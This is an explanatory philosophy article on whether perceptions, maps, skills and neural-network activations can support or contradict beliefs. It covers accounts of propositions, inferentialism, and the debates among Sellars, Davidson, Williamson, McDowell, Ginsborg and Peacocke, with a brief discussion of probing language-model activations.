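# Can Non-Propositional Representations Support or Contradict Beliefs? Perception, Tacit Knowledge and Reading Beliefs from Neural Networks

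## What is a proposition, and which representations are not propositional?

To believe something, such as that snow is white or that there is a mug on the desk, is roughly to take it to be true. Philosophers call what a believer takes to be true a proposition, and most of them hold that believing is a relation to a proposition. Propositions can contradict or support one another, which explains how one belief can conflict with another or give a reason for it. But much of what guides people is less obviously propositional, such as seeing the mug, having a rough mental map of a town, or knowing how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, work by passing long lists of numbers from one stage to the next. Philosophers disagree about whether states like these can contradict or support a belief, and this disagreement also matters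 for researchers who try to read beliefs out of neural networks.

### Propositions and the attitudes

A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" use different sentences to say the same thing, and what they both say is a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Propositions therefore can't be particular thoughts in one person's head, which nobody else can have, or concrete facts, which are never false. A sentence is true or false only because it expresses a true or false proposition.

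A propositional attitude is a state that relates a subject to a proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts or fears it. Credence is a graded form of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

Buchanan and Grzankowski (2019), in *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes*, point out that calling a proposition the "object" of a belief is a little misleading. Mary's love for Bill is about Bill, but her belief that snow is white is about snow, not a proposition. The proposition is the belief's content, which fixes how Mary takes the world to be. Someone could even fear a proposition, as other people fear a growling dog, without having a view on whether it is true. Buchanan and Grzankowski conclude that propositions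 play a modest role in the theory of mind. We use them to keep track of how a subject's states represent things, and for that purpose they need not have parts or represent anything themselves.

Beliefs also differ in whether they are active. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry believes plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about ties. He has the belief occurrently when the judgment comes to mind, and dispositionally the rest of the time, including when he is asleep.

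### Structured propositions and sets of worlds

Philosophers agree far more about the role propositions play than about what propositions are. On one account, a proposition is a structure made of parts. "Jason loves Patty" expresses a proposition with parts for Jason, the relation of loving, and Patty, in that order. "Patty loves Jason" expresses a different proposition because the order is different. Followers of Gottlob Frege think the parts are something like concepts, or ways of thinking of things, while followers of Bertrand Russell think they are the things themselves, so that Jason himself is part of the proposition.

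The rival account grew out of the logic of possibility and necessity in the late 1950s and 1960s. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. To believe a proposition is to take the actual world to be in that set. This account is mathematically convenient, but it can't distinguish between claims that are true in exactly the same worlds. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible world, so they express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) points out that, on this account, anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number. Structured propositions avoid this result because the two claims have different parts. However, it is unclear whether "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved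 by John" should count as two structured propositions, and what turns a list of parts, which is neither true nor false, into something that is one or the other.

Whether a representation other than a sentence is propositional can depend on which account of propositions we accept. On the possible-worlds account, a map has a proposition as its content because it rules some possibilities in and others out. That is not enough if propositions are structures built from concepts. Camp objects in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that the possible-worlds account threatens to make the question trivial, because it counts everything that can be true or false as propositional and leaves the differences between maps, pictures and sentences to be explained in other terms.

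### Contradiction and support

Two contents contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. That a die landed on six contradicts that it landed on an odd number. (They could both be false, if it landed on two. Logicians call such a pair contraries and keep "contradictories" for pairs of which exactly one must be true, but the looser sense is the useful one here.)

A content *e* supports a content *h* if *e* entails *h*, so that *h* is true in every world where *e* is, or if *e* makes *h* more probable:

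P(*h* given *e*) > P(*h*)

The proposition that a die landed on six entails that it landed on an even number. The reverse does not hold, but learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Evidence can also count against a hypothesis without contradicting it. For example, a roll below four lowers the probability of an even number from 1/2 to 1/3 but does not rule it out.

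These definitions work badly for necessary truths. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so every proposition entails it, and "the coffee is cold" therefore supports the claim that there is no largest prime. Structured propositions distinguish this theorem from other theorems, but a better account of support would also need some notion of proof or relevance.

The definitions work well enough for ordinary claims about the world. They require a content on each side of the relation, but they do not mention sentences or concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a perceptual experience as of rain as an example of evidence that supports the content of a belief. By the definition above, the experience can do this only if it has a content that can take the place of *e*. Otherwise, the proposition that the person is having such an experience supports the belief, rather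 than the experience itself. Philosophers who hold that only propositions can be reasons for belief emphasize this point.

### Three meanings of "non-propositional"

In one sense, a representation is non-propositional if its format, the way it is built and its parts combine, is unlike a sentence's. For example, a map and a sentence can both record that a peak lies 15 km north of a river. If you change "15" to "20" in the sentence, no other sentence changes, and somebody has to work out what follows for the peak's distance from the coast and its bearing from the oasis. Moving the peak on the map changes both of these as well.

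Camp tries to define a sentence-like format without simply calling it the format that sentences have. The operations that build propositions, such as joining a subject to a predicate, share four features. They combine a few discrete elements at a time, accept almost any kind of element, give the elements unequal roles, and can take their own results as inputs, which produces nested structure. Camp argues that maps do not work like this. A marker can stand for anything, but putting it on a map can only mean that the thing it stands for is at that place. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi disagree and treat a coloured patch as a predicate that applies to a region. Camp grants that their analysis gets the truth conditions of simple maps largely right, and disputes only that maps get their truth conditions in the way sentences do. A map can therefore differ from a sentence in format and still be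 true or false.

"Non-propositional" can also mean non-conceptual. A state has non-conceptual content if its subject can be in it without having the concepts needed to specify how it represents the world. Reports of belief have to use concepts the believer has. If a driver believes that the car is in the driveway, it would be wrong to report that belief in the vocabulary of particle physics, even if a physicist could describe the same state of affairs that way, because the driver doesn't think of it in those terms. Perception seems less restricted, since a person can see a precise shade of red without having a concept of that shade.

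The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) follows Richard Heck in separating two readings of the claim that perception is nonconceptual. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. On the state view, they may have the same kind, but a person needs the relevant concepts to believe it and not to see it. The distinction matters for support because, if perception and belief share one kind of content, a person can believe exactly what they see, and perceptions can stand in logical relations to beliefs without further explanation. José Luis Bermúdez doubts that the state view can stand alone, because it doesn't explain why belief should need concepts when perception does not. Anyone who takes propositions to be sets of possible worlds is more or less committed to the state view, since such sets contain no concepts and all content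 is therefore nonconceptual.

In the last and most drastic sense, a non-propositional representation has no accuracy conditions. A representation's accuracy conditions are how the world would have to be for it to be correct, and some states seem to have none. Mary's love for Bill is about somebody, but nothing about the world could make it accurate. Such a state cannot contradict a belief in the sense defined above, because nothing in it could be true or false.

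Accuracy conditions need not be all-or-nothing. Tim Crane argues that pictures can be more or less accurate but never true, and so are not propositional. Camp replies that people call maps true or false, and often judge a long book by how accurate it is. If accuracy comes in degrees, defining contradiction as "cannot both be true" needs some adjustment before it applies to a portrait.

### Activations, weights and probes

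A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer uses the list of numbers before it to compute a new list of numbers, called its activation. This computation depends on a much larger collection of numbers, the weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay fixed while the network is in use, but the activations change with each input. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text.

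A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs a few hundred true and false statements through the network, records one layer's activations for each, and fits a formula, often a weighted sum, that separates the true statements from the false ones. The researcher then tests whether the formula also works on statements not used to fit it. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains.

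Much of the early work concerned grammar. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers found that they could recover a rich catalogue of linguistic properties from activations, according to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who warn that it takes care to say what follows from the presence of information in a network. A working probe establishes that the activations carry the information, not that the network makes any use of it. (A doctor can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, and the bones hold no opinion on the matter.)

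In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies the vocabulary of belief to neural networks. On his account, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. He explains that finding concepts in the activations is not enough to identify an attitude, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and it might have either one as a goal, a prediction or a mere supposition.

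### Placing the cases

| Case | Sentence-like format? | Requires concepts? | Accuracy conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation, such as an itch | No | No | Disputed |
| Visual experience | Usually thought not | Disputed | Yes, on most accounts |
| Map | Disputed | Probably not, for maps in the brain | Yes |
| Skill | Not evidently | Disputed | Disputed |
| Network activation | Unknown in general | Unclear what would count | Only if it represents something |

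Some philosophers of mind, including Michael Tye, hold that bodily sensations represent disturbances in the body. If so, a pain that seems to be in an amputated foot is inaccurate, and even an itch can be correct or incorrect, though it seems to be the clearest example of a state that can't be. The main dispute about visual experience is whether its content is conceptual. John McDowell and Bill Brewer have argued that experience can justify belief only if the two share the same kind of content, and Heck and Christopher Peacocke deny this.

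The makers and readers of paper maps have concepts, so the question of whether a map requires concepts is more interesting for the cognitive maps that mammals use to find their way. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that these maps are probably non-conceptual, because their structure seems to differ from that of beliefs and desires. Chalmers is willing to call such states generalized propositional attitudes, his term for any belief-like or goal-like state whose content can be given as a set of worlds or a spatial structure. These views conflict less than their labels suggest, because a mouse's map could lack concepts and differ from a sentence in format, and still be wrong about where the food is.

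Skills are harder to classify, because riding a bicycle succeeds or fails, which is not obviously the same as being accurate or inaccurate. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to ride is knowing a proposition, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. Adrian Cussins instead explains the non-conceptual content of experience in terms of abilities, so that a person may represent a place by being able to get around in it.

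Part of the difficulty with activations is that machine-learning researchers and philosophers use the word "representation" differently. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning researchers often apply it to any pattern of activation. Philosophers reserve it for an internal item whose function is to carry information about something else and so to guide behaviour. They also distinguish the vehicle, here a pattern of numbers, from the content, which is what the pattern stands for. Considered only as a vehicle, a list of numbers has no accuracy conditions and contradicts nothing. The pattern does have accuracy conditions if the network uses it to stand for the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris, but not if it stands only for the Eiffel Tower, because there is then nothing yet to be right or wrong about.

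The discussion so far assumes that beliefs are propositional, but a minority of philosophers reject this. *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?* describes cases in which a report of the form "S believes that p" is true but, according to the paper, there is no proposition for "that p" to refer to. It suggests that belief can relate people to other kinds of entity. *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* goes further and argues that the most basic kind of believing, which people share with other animals, does not represent situations in a way that could be true or false. If that is right, some beliefs, like itches, are non-propositional, and a dog can believe things without any of its beliefs contradicting another in the sense defined here.

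## Why would only propositions support or contradict one another?

A person who sees rain through the window and comes to believe that it is raining seems to have an excellent reason for the belief, namely the experience of seeing rain. Many philosophers have argued that an experience cannot be a reason for a belief unless it has a proposition as its content. Their argument goes like this:

1. One mental state justifies another only through a logical or probabilistic relation between their contents, as when the first entails the second or makes it more probable.
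2. Only states with propositional content stand in such relations.
3. A bare sensation has no propositional content.
4. So a sensation can cause a belief but cannot justify it.

Premise 1 is inferentialism about justification, the view that if an experience gives a reason for a belief, it does so because its content entails the belief's content or makes it likely. Raleigh points out in *Against an Inferentialist Dogma* that this view does not require the believer to infer anything. Someone may come to believe that it is raining without any reasoning.

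Premise 2 requires accuracy conditions, but not concepts or a sentence-like format. This explains why defenders of non-conceptual content, such as Richard Heck, have tended to accept premise 1. They reply that perception has content of its own, so it is more than bare sensation.

The argument combines a claim about logic with a claim about justification, and the case for the first is much stronger. By definition, a state that could not be true or accurate doesn't contradict or entail anything. But no definition of entailment or probability can establish that only entailment or probabilistic support can justify a belief. Someone can accept that a headache entails nothing and still think, as James Pryor does, that having a headache justifies the belief that one has a headache.

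### Fries, Popper and the end of the regress

Popper (1935), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, took the problem from the German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843). If scientists are not to accept statements as dogma, they must justify them. But if a justification has to be a logical argument, then "statements can be justified only by statements", and each supporting statement needs the support of another. Fries thought this left three options: accept some statement without justification, which is dogmatism; go on giving arguments forever; or let perceptual experience justify statements, which Popper called psychologism. Fries chose the third, teaching that the senses give us immediate knowledge and that this justifies the knowledge we put into words.

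Popper objected that every description goes beyond what experience provides. "Here is a glass of water" implies that the glass and the water behave in certain lawlike ways, which no single experience can establish. Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, had tried to base science on "protocol sentences" that record experiences. Popper thought this was the same mistake of trying to justify statements by experience, put in different words. Nobody would defend a proof by reporting that they felt strongly convinced when they checked its steps, and he saw no reason why such a report should be better evidence in physics.

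The comparison with proofs is a little unfair, since seeing a glass of water at least appears to put us in contact with what the statement is about, and a feeling of conviction does not. Kelley Ross makes a related complaint in *Sir Karl Popper (1902-1994)*, from the Proceedings of the Friesian School. On Ross's reading, Fries did not rely on a subjective sense of certainty at all, and we justify reports of experience by referring to objects other people can inspect too. Milkov (2012), in *Karl Popper's Debt to Leonard Nelson*, also denies that Fries was doing ordinary psychology. Fries's immediate knowledge included a dim grasp of the first principles of mathematics and science. Reflection can make these principles clear, though no argument can prove them.

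Popper's own answer was that scientists decide which reports to accept. These reports, which he called basic statements, each assert that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, for example that there is a raven in a certain region. A test of a theory stops at basic statements on which investigators can easily agree, and anyone who doubts one can test it further by deriving consequences from it. Popper admitted that this has something of all three of Fries's options, but he thought each was harmless in this form. The accepted statements are dogmas only until someone tests them again, and the regress is harmless because nobody is trying to prove anything. A basic statement can be justified by experiences "no more than by thumping the table", although experiences do help to cause the decision to accept it.

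He compared the decision to a jury's verdict. The jurors follow a procedure to answer a question of fact, and their convictions motivate the answer but do not justify it. The judge gives reasons for the judgment, deriving it from the verdict and the law.

A jury hears evidence before it decides, but Popper seems to have left the scientist with none. *Karl Popper's Theory of the Empirical Basis* describes the standard criticism that if we have no reason to think the accepted basic statements true, we have no reason to prefer a theory that has survived its tests to one that has failed them. Musgrave (2009), in *Experience and perceptual belief*, defends Popper by distinguishing the act of believing from what a person believes. Seeing the raven is a reason for someone to believe that a raven is there, but it is not a reason for the proposition itself, as a premise in an argument would be. If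 this reading of Popper is right, he accepted premise 2 but not premise 1, at least as a claim about when people are right to believe things. His remark about statements is also conditional on demanding a logical argument, and it leaves open whether we should always demand one.

### Sellars's dilemma

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that experience gives people knowledge that depends on no other knowledge. He began with sense-datum theories, which hold that perception starts with direct awareness of items such as a red patch in the visual field. Defenders of these theories took such awareness to be the foundation of all our knowledge of the world. But a red patch is a particular thing, and people know facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. If "it is particulars which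 are sensed", then sensing is not knowing, and it supplies no premise from which anything could follow. If people sense facts, then sensing may well be knowledge, but it no longer looks like something a newborn baby could do.

Sellars put the second half of the dilemma as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Anyone who senses a red item thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
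- People do have to learn how to know that something is of a certain kind.

Giving up the first claim makes sensation a non-cognitive fact, which might still be necessary for knowledge but would not itself be knowledge. Giving up the second separates sense data from the tickles and itches that were supposed to be everyday examples of them. Most empiricists are reluctant to give up the third, because seeing that something is red means classing it with other red things, which they think takes learning and perhaps language.

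Sellars accepted that people can know things by looking, and he explained how using reports such as "This is green". A thermometer responds reliably to temperature but doesn't know anything, so a reliable tendency to say "This is green" in front of green things is not enough for knowledge. The speaker must also know that such reports are a reliable sign of green things in normal light. This seems to start a regress, since the speaker could have learned that only from earlier observations, which would have required the same knowledge. Sellars replied that the speaker must remember now that the earlier cases occurred, but need not have known it at the time. He wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we place it "in the logical space of reasons", where a person can justify what they say.

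On Sellars's account, observation involves no inference but still depends on other knowledge, including general knowledge that observation was supposed to support. This is a strong objection to treating raw sensation as knowledge. It is less effective against the view that perception can represent how things are without being knowledge and without using learned concepts. Heck and others have argued that perception is a state of this kind, which would be neither sensing a mere particular nor knowing a fact.

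### Davidson: causes and reasons

Donald Davidson gave the best-known statement of the view in 1983: "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". He argued that sensations are not propositional attitudes, so their relation to beliefs must be causal rather than logical, and a causal explanation "does not show how or why the belief is justified".

Davidson's slogan is stronger than the premises at the start of this section, which would allow a perceptual experience to justify a belief if the experience had propositional content. But he had some reason to mention belief in particular, because propositional content is not enough to make a state justify a belief. The content of my hope that it will rain tomorrow entails that it will rain, but the hope gives me no reason to expect rain. So even an inferentialist has to say which attitudes can justify beliefs, as well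 as which contents entail which.

Howard-Snyder, in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*, tries several reconstructions of Davidson's argument and rejects them all. If Davidson meant that causation is the only relation between an experience and a belief, he was wrong, since there are many others. If he meant that it is one relation among several, it doesn't follow that experience can't justify belief. Philosophers who think it can have never held that causation is enough. They add, for example, that the experience must make the belief likely to be true, or that the believer must have no good reason to distrust it.

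Davidson elsewhere gave a different reason, that the cause of a perceptual belief is "an event in the world or in our sensory apparatus" and not a proposition or a belief. Howard-Snyder replies that beliefs are in the world too. This seems right. A belief causes things because it is a state of somebody's mind or brain, and it stands in logical relations because of its content. Being a cause therefore can't disqualify anything from being a reason, and Davidson's argument rests entirely on the claim that sensations lack content.

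Howard-Snyder also argues that even this would not be enough. Suppose first that to be justified is to believe responsibly, without breaking any intellectual duty. People systematically deceived by a demon could do that even though their experiences would not make their beliefs likely to be true, so premise 1 is false on this conception. (One could reply that we have a duty to rely only on grounds that actually lead to the truth.) Suppose instead that justification requires a belief to be likely to be true. Someone is pinched, feels a little pain, and believes that they feel pain. The pain makes the belief extremely likely to be true. Howard-Snyder insists that the pain itself does this, as well as the proposition that the person is in pain, and concludes that a state without propositional content can confirm a belief.

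This does not obviously refute premise 2. In probability theory, only events, meaning sets of possible outcomes, can raise a probability, and on the possible-worlds account such a set is much the same thing as a proposition. Smoke has no content, but the proposition that there is smoke raises the probability of fire. The pain seems to work the same way, since the proposition that the person is in pain raises the probability that the belief is true. Still, the example shows that a state can make a belief probable by occurring, whether or not the state has content. An inferentialist will answer that smoke gives nobody a reason until they notice it. That answer works less well for pain, because people normally feel the pains they have.

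### Williamson on what evidence does

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) contains a more careful argument, which Raleigh sets out in detail. Williamson ultimately argues that a person's evidence consists of the propositions they know, and one step in his argument is the claim that all evidence is propositional. He grants that we call other things evidence, such as a bloodied knife or an ache, but argues that evidence serves three main functions in our thinking and that only propositions can serve them.

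A hypothesis can explain the evidence. When detectives ask for an explanation of a knife, they want to know why there is blood on it, or why it was in the hall. In each case, what they want explained is *that* something is so.

Evidence can also make a hypothesis more or less probable. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the knife was used in an attack and *e* the evidence that there is blood on it. By Bayes's theorem,

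P(*h* given *e*) = P(*e* given *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Suppose that *h* starts with a probability of 0.2, and that the probability of blood is 0.9 if the knife was used and 0.1 if it was not. Then P(*e*) is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and learning *e* raises the probability of *h* to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The calculation needs a probability for *e*, so *e* has to be something that can have one, such as the proposition that there is blood on the knife, rather than the knife itself.

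Finally, evidence can rule out a hypothesis by being inconsistent with it. If our evidence is that there is blood on the knife, we can deduce that the hypothesis that the knife is spotless is false. We can deduce things only from propositions, so evidence that rules out a hypothesis in this way must be propositional.

Raleigh raises a doubt about explanation. Propositions are abstract, with no location and no effects. Perhaps we want to explain the concrete knife and its history, even if we have to use propositions to ask about them. This seems the weakest of Williamson's three points. The other two are hard to reject, at least for anyone who understands probability and inconsistency in the usual way.

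But all of them concern reasoning from evidence that a person already has, not how the person got it. Williamson is much less strict than Davidson on that question. He writes that "experiences provide evidence; they do not consist of propositions". When someone sees the bloodied knife, the experience makes the proposition that there is blood on the knife part of that person's evidence. Raleigh thinks this is very close to saying that a non-propositional experience can justify a belief, and that the remaining disagreement is largely about what to call a "reason".

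That may go slightly too far. Working eyes and good light also help make it possible to know that there is blood on the knife, but nobody would call them reasons for believing it. Williamson could say the same of experience. Raleigh's argument depends on a difference between experience and these other conditions, presumably that experience is conscious and the state of the optic nerve is not.

### Experience in scientific reports

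Scientists mostly work with evidence that somebody has already put into words or numbers. The philosopher John Norton argues that philosophers of science should start with evidence in this form too. *The Propositional Representation of Experience* (Norton, 2025) distinguishes a cognitive notion of experiences, as mental states that the senses produce, from a propositional one, as statements of what people observed or measured.

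Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas are one of his examples. Mendel reported that 253 hybrid plants gave 7,324 seeds, of which 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. In another experiment, 258 plants gave 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, a ratio of 3.01 to 1. Mendel had to look at peas and judge which were wrinkled, but readers can assess how well his figures support a three-to-one ratio without knowing what looking at the peas was like, and he wrote the report so that it would not matter who had looked.

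The same is true of the radio signal that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson announced in 1965. Their antenna in New Jersey registered a temperature about 3.5 degrees higher than they expected, and the excess was the same in every direction and every season. It took physicists decades to find out what they needed to know, which was whether the measurement was accurate, whether something on Earth was producing the signal, and whether it supported a hot big bang, but they did not need to refute the suggestion that a demon was deceiving Penzias and Wilson.

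These examples support premise 2, because Norton is interested in the relations of deductive and inductive logic, which hold between propositions. They do not support premise 1, and Norton does not claim that they do. He proposes leaving it to epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification in general, to explain how seeing a pea justifies the first statement about it.

The division is not perfectly clean. Astronomers who timed when stars crossed a line in the telescope differed systematically, so they had to correct each observer's figures by an amount known as the personal equation. How an observer's mind worked therefore affected what the figures supported. But once the astronomers had measured the difference, the correction was one more proposition to take into account.

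### Why inferentialism seems obvious

Many philosophers have accepted premise 1, but surprisingly few have argued for it. Raleigh collects statements of the premise, and in most of them the philosopher reports being unable to imagine any alternative. Michael Huemer finds it "difficult to understand" how an experience without propositional content could be the basis for a belief. Jack Lyons wrote in 2008 that such a state could not justify beliefs "any more than a rock or my dog can". Apart from Williamson's, the only developed argument Raleigh finds is Hannah Ginsborg's. Raleigh also suggests some confusions that might make the premise look more obvious than it is.

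The most important distinction is between having a reason and being able to state it. When someone asks me why I believe something, I have to answer with a statement. That doesn't make the reason itself a statement, just as describing a dog doesn't make the dog a statement.

In *The Myth of the Given*, Chisholm (1964) considered whether experience, which is not itself a claim, could end the regress of justification. Carnap had proposed the rule that anyone who sees a key may accept the statement "there lies a key". Chisholm replied that we can still ask what justifies the person in thinking they see a key. They might say that it is shaped like one, that it is in the lock, and that they remember a key usually being there. He concluded that appealing to observation does not end such questions. Perhaps it doesn't, but the person could still have had a perfectly good reason before anyone asked.

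Chisholm himself did not think that all justification was a matter of logic. Norton quotes a later book in which Chisholm rejected premise 1, holding that his present sense experiences made it evident to him that he was seeing a sheep, although they could not be said to give that proposition inductive support.

Raleigh also warns against assuming that having a reason always involves reasoning. Jay Rosenberg argued that nothing can be a reason unless it can serve as a premise or a conclusion. But reasoning takes people from beliefs they already hold to new ones, so it cannot be how they acquired their first beliefs about the world. Ernest Sosa observed that even the simplest perceptual belief depends on the absence of evidence against it. Someone who believes their eyes would stop if enough people credibly told them they were wrong. This may show that complete justification always involves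 some inference, but it does not show that experience contributes nothing of its own.

Raleigh then offers some cases that are awkward for inferentialists. In one, a person watching traffic has an experience whose content is that cars are moving from left to right. The experience seems to justify beliefs about the cars, but also the beliefs that it is a visual experience and that it is changing quickly. No proposition about cars entails either of those last two beliefs. An inferentialist could deny that the person has any justification for them, hold that the experience represents itself as well as the traffic, or posit a further state, a kind of inner impression, that represents the experience. Raleigh reports that he finds no such state when he attends to his own mind, but admits that this evidence settles very little. He argues that inferentialists have to accept one of these theories,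 and that none of them is obvious.

Raleigh also accuses some inferentialists of a double standard. Many of them think that perceptual experience has propositional content and can therefore justify beliefs. If so, the visual system takes in light, which has no content, and produces a state that can justify beliefs. Raleigh compares it to a mother bird that chews up worms because her chicks can't digest them raw. If the visual system can respond to something without content, it is not clear why it should be unintelligible that our capacity to form beliefs can too. He acknowledges that producing a state that justifies other states differs from producing one that is itself justified, but inferentialists have yet to explain why the difference matters. The objection does not affect Davidson, who denied that experience justifies anything, or Lyons, who in *Two dogmas of empirical justification*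 also doubts that perceptual beliefs get their justification from experiences.

So there is no compelling argument for premise 1. Rejecting it might allow experiences without content to justify beliefs, but not to contradict them. Suppose that seeing a white wall is just being aware of the wall and its whiteness, and represents nothing. The experience might still justify the belief that the wall is white, which contradicts the belief that the wall is green. But the experience itself contradicts neither belief, because nothing in it could be false.

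## How could an experience justify a belief?

Even if inferentialism has no compelling argument behind it, its critics still need to explain how an experience could justify a belief. Cahen (2010), in *Perception and Nonconceptual Apprehension*, presents the difficulty as three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- Some perceptions give people reasons.
- Only belief-like states give people reasons.
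- No perception is belief-like.

Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up. John McDowell gives up the last and holds that experience has the same kind of content as belief. Peacocke, Pryor and Heck think states quite unlike beliefs can give people reasons, although they disagree about how. Jack Lyons denies that perceptions give reasons at all, and gives a different explanation of why it is usually fine to believe what we see.

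### Two senses of "reason"

Someone who believes that it rained in the night might say her reason is that the streets are wet. A friend explaining her belief might say instead that she *believes* the streets are wet. Ginsborg (2006), in *Reasons for Belief*, argues that these are reasons in two different senses. The first is a fact that, as she sees it, counts in favour of her belief about the rain, which I will call a favouring fact. The second is a state of mind that makes that belief rational from her point of view, which I will call a rationalizing state.

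A person can have a rationalizing state without a favouring fact. If I wrongly believe that the freezer door is open, nothing about the freezer favours the belief that the food will melt, but I can still reasonably believe it.

A state also does not rationalize a belief merely by causing it, even if the two concern related subjects. Suppose a woman sees a doctor because she believes she is overweight, and the doctor tells her that her cholesterol is high and that she needs to exercise. Her belief about her weight helped cause her belief that she needs to exercise, and overweight people typically need exercise. But her weight was not her reason for the second belief unless she took it to be one. Ginsborg concludes that a state rationalizes a belief only if the person in that state takes some fact to favour the belief.

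People asked why they believe that something is square may well answer, "Because it looks square." McDowell treats such answers as evidence that experiences are reasons for beliefs. Ginsborg replies that they only show that people can cite facts about how things look, just as they can cite the fact that the streets are wet as a reason to believe it rained. Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for a belief. He never denied that people can cite such facts, only that an experience could make a belief rational without some belief about the experience.

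In *Is Perception a Source of Reasons?*, Echeverri objects that if the reasons people cite are facts, it is unclear what reason a person has when they misperceive something. Ginsborg allows for "supposed facts" in such cases, but Echeverri finds it unclear what being presented with a supposed fact would involve. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it does not affect Ginsborg's reply to McDowell, which relies only on the distinction between what people cite and the states they are in.

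### McDowell: experience already has conceptual content

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell agrees with Davidson that a bare sensation could not be a reason for a belief, but denies that experiences are bare sensations. When someone looks at a square tile, it appears to her that the tile is square. This appearance involves the concept *square*, as does the belief that the tile is square. To form that belief, she only has to accept what appears to be so.

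Echeverri compares this step with the logical rule of repetition, which takes a reasoner from asserting *p* to asserting *p* again. On McDowell's view, a perceiver starts with *p* unasserted and then asserts it. This leaves room for error, because she can accept a misleading appearance. She can also refuse to accept one, as people do when they know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal, even though the arrowheads at the ends still make them look unequal.

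McDowell thought that if the world only caused our beliefs and never gave us reasons for them, they would lack justification and would not even be about the world. Thinking would be "frictionless spinning in a void". He therefore describes successful perception as openness to facts. On his view, when someone sees that the tile is square, the fact itself is present to her, not an image between her and the tile.

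Ginsborg tests this view on one of McDowell's own examples. A woman sees a brown sweater but wrongly thinks that the lighting makes it impossible to judge colours, so she forms no belief about its colour. McDowell says that she still has a reason to believe that it is brown. Ginsborg argues that the woman can't take the fact that the sweater is brown as her reason, because anyone who did would have to treat it as conclusive, and would then believe that the sweater is brown. She could take the fact that it *looks* brown as a reason, and think that her doubts about the lighting outweigh it. But that is a fact about appearances, and McDowell wanted her reason to be the fact about the sweater.

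McDowell answers that the sweater's colour is available to her in experience, even if she doesn't make use of it. Ginsborg replies that facts can be available in all sorts of ways. The presence of a bowl of fruit in plain view is also available to a dinner guest who is too absorbed in conversation to notice it. McDowell could point out that the woman is conscious of the sweater's colour, while the guest is not conscious of the fruit. This is a real difference, but it doesn't make the colour the woman's own reason for believing anything, since she doesn't treat it as one.

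Ginsborg concludes that an experience can rationalize a belief, in Davidson's sense, only if having the experience already involves judging that things are as they appear. The argument is most convincing when applied to people who distrust their eyes. But people usually trust their eyes, and then it is hard to distinguish an experience that someone immediately accepts from one that includes acceptance.

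### More shades than concepts

A better-known objection to McDowell, called the richness argument, comes from Gareth Evans. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he observed that experience seems to represent many things the perceiver doesn't already have concepts for. Someone looking at paint cards can see the differences between dozens of reds but might have concepts only of red, scarlet and crimson. If her experience represents only what she already has concepts for, it is hard to see how it can represent the exact shade of each card.

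McDowell and his allies reply that she can think of a card's colour as *that shade* while she looks at it. The concept *that shade* is as precise as her experience, because it picks out the exact shade she sees.

*Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (Peacocke 2001) gives several reasons to doubt this reply. Nobody can think *that shape* without the general concept of a shape, but it is implausible that we need this concept to see things as having particular shapes. Two people might also see a figure in exactly the same way, even though one thinks of it as *that rectangle* and the other as *that straight-sided figure*.

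McDowell's defenders could appeal to a bare *that*, without a general concept such as *shade*. Peacocke agrees that people can think such thoughts. Someone hearing a clarinet might think "That's beautiful" of its timbre, and only later acquire the concept of timbre. But the thought is about the timbre, rather than the pitch or the loudness, because of the way the listener hears the sound. People can think *that shade* or *that sound* because they already have an experience that represents the shade or sound. So the experience can't consist of the concepts it makes available.

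I think this last point is Peacocke's best objection, though a follower of McDowell could say that the experience and the ability to think about it arrive together. Byrne (2013), in *Perception and conceptual content*, argues that the richness argument fails. He also finds fault with McDowell's case for conceptual content, which is based on the claim that experiences give reasons for beliefs.

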